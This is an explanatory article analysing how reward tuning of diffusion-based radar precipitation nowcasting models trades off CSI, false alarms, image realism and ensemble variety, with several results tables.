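With the new reward, FAR fell from 0.619 to 0.501 and CSI rose. The second GRPO run used twice as many inputs as the first, but a smaller run with the same number of inputs as the first and only 4 forecasts per input instead of 16 gave nearly the same result (CSI 0.325, FAR 0.510). The choice of reward, rather than GRPO itself or an unavoidable conflict between CSI and FAR, therefore caused the rise in false alarms, as the second explanation suggests.

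But the new reward made LPIPS much worse, at 0.256. Yu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO, which gives each forecast one score instead of correcting individual cells. Two other causes are possible. NowcastDiT's reward included LPIPS and the new one did not, so the generator was no longer rewarded for keeping its images sharp. NowcastDiT's version of GRPO also has no KL penalty, whereas SAPT has its anchor. Running GRPO on weighted errors with an added LPIPS term, and again with an anchor, would separate these causes.

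GRPO with the new reward did at least as well as SAPT on CSI and FAR. But SAPT had better image quality and needed only 1,536 inputs with one forecast each, while this GRPO run needed 8,000 inputs with 16 forecasts each.

### Tuning without the anchor

Yu and colleagues tested the anchor by varying its strength. For each input, they sampled four forecasts and calculated their spread, which is roughly how much the intensity in a cell differs between forecasts. They also measured CRPS, which is lower when the forecasts are closer to the observed rain and vary by an appropriate amount.

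| Anchor strength | CSI | FAR | LPIPS | Spread | CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.305 | 0.563 | 0.184 | 9.14 | 5.54 |
| 3.3 | 0.310 | 0.515 | 0.185 | 8.61 | 5.58 |
| 1.1 (default) | 0.317 | 0.498 | 0.189 | 7.81 | 5.73 |
| 0.37 | 0.324 | 0.488 | 0.202 | 6.15 | 6.16 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.483 | 0.299 | 1.12 | 7.52 |

Without an anchor, the generator had the best CSI and FAR in the table, but the spread fell by 88%, LPIPS worsened by more than half and CRPS by more than a third. Its four forecasts were almost the same blurred map, and the observed intensity usually fell outside the range they covered. Someone who looked only at CSI and FAR would choose this version. This is a clear case of the third explanation, because the two metrics don't measure something that forecasters need, and it can get worse while both metrics improve.

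The default anchor prevented most of the damage, though tuning still reduced the spread by 15% and worsened CRPS by 3%. The untuned ensemble already varied too little, with about 60% of the spread that would match its actual errors, and tuning with the default anchor lowered this to 51%. So a third metric did get worse when the other two improved, but only modestly at the default setting.

With the strongest anchor, tuning gave up only 6% of the spread and achieved 60% of the unanchored reduction in FAR, but just 20% of the unanchored gain in CSI. Most of the remaining gains in CSI came with larger losses of spread.

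In another experiment, the researchers changed which denoising steps the anchor covered. When they trained all ten steps, anchoring only the last improved CSI from 0.364 to 0.379 and FAR from 0.463 to 0.445 on the validation set, compared with anchoring all ten. But LPIPS worsened from 0.207 to 0.260, because the earlier steps could drift away from realistic maps without penalty.

### Why the forecasts become alike

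The generator's forecasts lose variety because of how the loss function scores them. Yu and colleagues prove this by considering a single set of past radar images. The random noise that makes samples differ contains no information about the coming weather, so the generator's expected loss is the average of the expected losses of the maps it samples. An average cannot be lower than its lowest member. A generator that always returns the map with the lowest expected loss therefore does at least as well as any generator that varies its output.

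This argument applies not only to SAPT but to any target that averages scores given to forecasts one at a time, including an average CSI or fractions skill score. A reward that includes LPIPS may favour a sharper map, but it still doesn't directly reward producing different maps. CRPS is different because it compares the members of an ensemble with each other as well as with the observation. Suppose a cell is equally likely to have an intensity of 0 or 100. A generator that always returns 0 has an expected CRPS of 50, while one that returns each value half of the time has an expected CRPS of 25.

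The proof also accounts for the blurring. For a single threshold, the forecast intensity that minimises SAPT's loss in a cell is

x = τ + T × ln[q / (κ(1 − q))]

where q is the chance that the intensity reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 133, a T of 10 and a κ of 1, the best forecast is 111 for a chance of 10%, 133 for 50% and 155 for 90%. When the position of a storm is uncertain, these chances change gradually from one cell to the next, so the best map does too. Real storms have sharp edges and small intense cores.

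This explains how CSI and LPIPS can conflict, which the perception-distortion theorem does not predict. LPIPS penalises a smooth map for its missing texture, while the weighted error rewards smoothness wherever the location is uncertain. The first explanation therefore partly applies here, but the conflict is between the weighted-error loss and realism rather than between CSI and FAR.

### What variety is worth

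One experiment without reward tuning suggests what a forecaster loses when samples become alike. *Diffusion-Based Refinement for Kilometer-Scale Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting* compared its 30-map ensemble with the single fixed forecast it refines. In two Korean storms in 2023, raising an alarm wherever at least 30% of the maps had heavy rain caught 38% to 47% of the heavy-rain cells the fixed forecast had missed, and about 95% of those the fixed forecast had caught.

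The drawback was false alarms on fewer than 1% of the cells that the fixed forecast had correctly left clear. Like the false-alarm rate, this share can look small even when many alarms are wrong. Across the whole test period, though, CSI and CRPS improved as the ensemble grew from 1 to 30 members. If the members were identical, neither the ensemble's size nor the alarm rule would matter.

Variety also lets people with different needs use the same forecast. A city that can cheaply close an underpass might act on a 20% chance of heavy rain, while an airport might wait for 70%. The unanchored generator gives both nearly the same yes-or-no map. That map may suit someone whose costs match the weights in the loss, but others can't recover the probabilities they need from it.

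For the same reason, it is unclear how much of SAPT's gain reflects better forecasting. Yu and colleagues calculated CSI and FAR on one sampled map per input. Even a perfect generator's samples score worse on both metrics than a map that marks every cell where rain is likely enough, so tuning can improve the scores by pulling each sample towards such a map. A fairer comparison would apply an alarm rule to the untuned generator's ensemble and check whether the tuned forecasts still do better. They might, since FAR fell considerably in the strongly anchored run with little loss of variety, but the paper does not include that comparison.

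### Different weights on false alarms

The conflict between CSI and FAR reappears after tuning. Yu and colleagues varied the weight on false alarms and kept the generator and the anchor unchanged. The scale in the table is the largest weight they aimed for at each rain intensity, and the last row uses the weight that targets FAR alone. These are validation scores, so they can't be compared with the test scores above.

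| Weight on false alarms | Hit rate | CSI | FAR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of 0.8 | 0.479 | 0.368 | 0.478 | 0.208 |
| Scale of 0.99 (default) | 0.464 | 0.365 | 0.466 | 0.208 |
| Scale of 1.2 | 0.450 | 0.360 | 0.454 | 0.209 |
| FAR weight | 0.405 | 0.345 | 0.418 | 0.219 |

Each step down the table improves FAR and worsens CSI, as expected from the first explanation. The weight has a smooth effect, so a developer can choose the balance between the two metrics. This choice hardly affects LPIPS near the default setting. The results in the last row are far less extreme than those from tuning on FAR preferences alone, because the weight stays fixed during training.

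These runs may not be on the frontier for the two metrics. SAPT's standard form, which trains and anchors only the last step, reached a CSI of 0.373 and a FAR of 0.460 on the same validation set. Both are better than in the default row, but LPIPS was worse, at 0.215, so neither version is better on all three metrics.

### Larger generators and different sampling

Larger untuned generators did better on CSI, FAR and LPIPS at once. From the smallest version (51 million parameters) to the largest (693 million), CSI rose from 0.288 to 0.297, FAR fell from 0.556 to 0.505 and LPIPS fell from 0.197 to 0.179. These versions did not use guidance. The next table compares guided generators before and after SAPT.

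| Parameters | CSI before | CSI after | FAR before | FAR after | LPIPS before | LPIPS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 million | 0.304 | 0.319 | 0.577 | 0.502 | 0.190 | 0.195 |
| 115 million | 0.305 | 0.317 | 0.564 | 0.498 | 0.184 | 0.189 |
| 364 million | 0.303 | 0.309 | 0.547 | 0.486 | 0.178 | 0.185 |
| 693 million | 0.301 | 0.302 | 0.538 | 0.489 | 0.173 | 0.183 |

After tuning, the smallest generator beat the largest untuned one on CSI and FAR, but not on LPIPS. More capacity had improved both the event scores and the images, while tuning improved the event scores but made the images slightly worse.

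The gain in CSI from tuning almost disappeared at the largest size. The more convincing of Yu and colleagues' two explanations is that they chose the weight on false alarms for the second-smallest generator and reused it for the others. Larger generators were already more cautious, so the same weight made them too cautious. Tuning lowered the largest one's hit rate from 0.371 to 0.360. A smaller weight might restore the gain in CSI, but they did not test one at that size. They also suggest that the largest generator is approaching the limit of what anyone can predict from the radar images, but that cannot be the whole reason, since the smallest generator reached a higher CSI from the same data.

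Part of the worsening in LPIPS after tuning depends on how the generator samples. The standard schedule spaces the ten denoising steps unevenly. With even spacing and no retraining, the tuned 115-million-parameter generator had a CSI of 0.320, a FAR of 0.509 and an LPIPS of 0.173. All three are better than the untuned generator's scores under the standard schedule (0.305, 0.563 and 0.184). Even spacing also improved the untuned generator's LPIPS, to 0.167, so tuning still worsened LPIPS when both generators used the same schedule. The researchers did not report the spread of the forecasts made with even spacing, so it is unclear whether even spacing also preserves variety.
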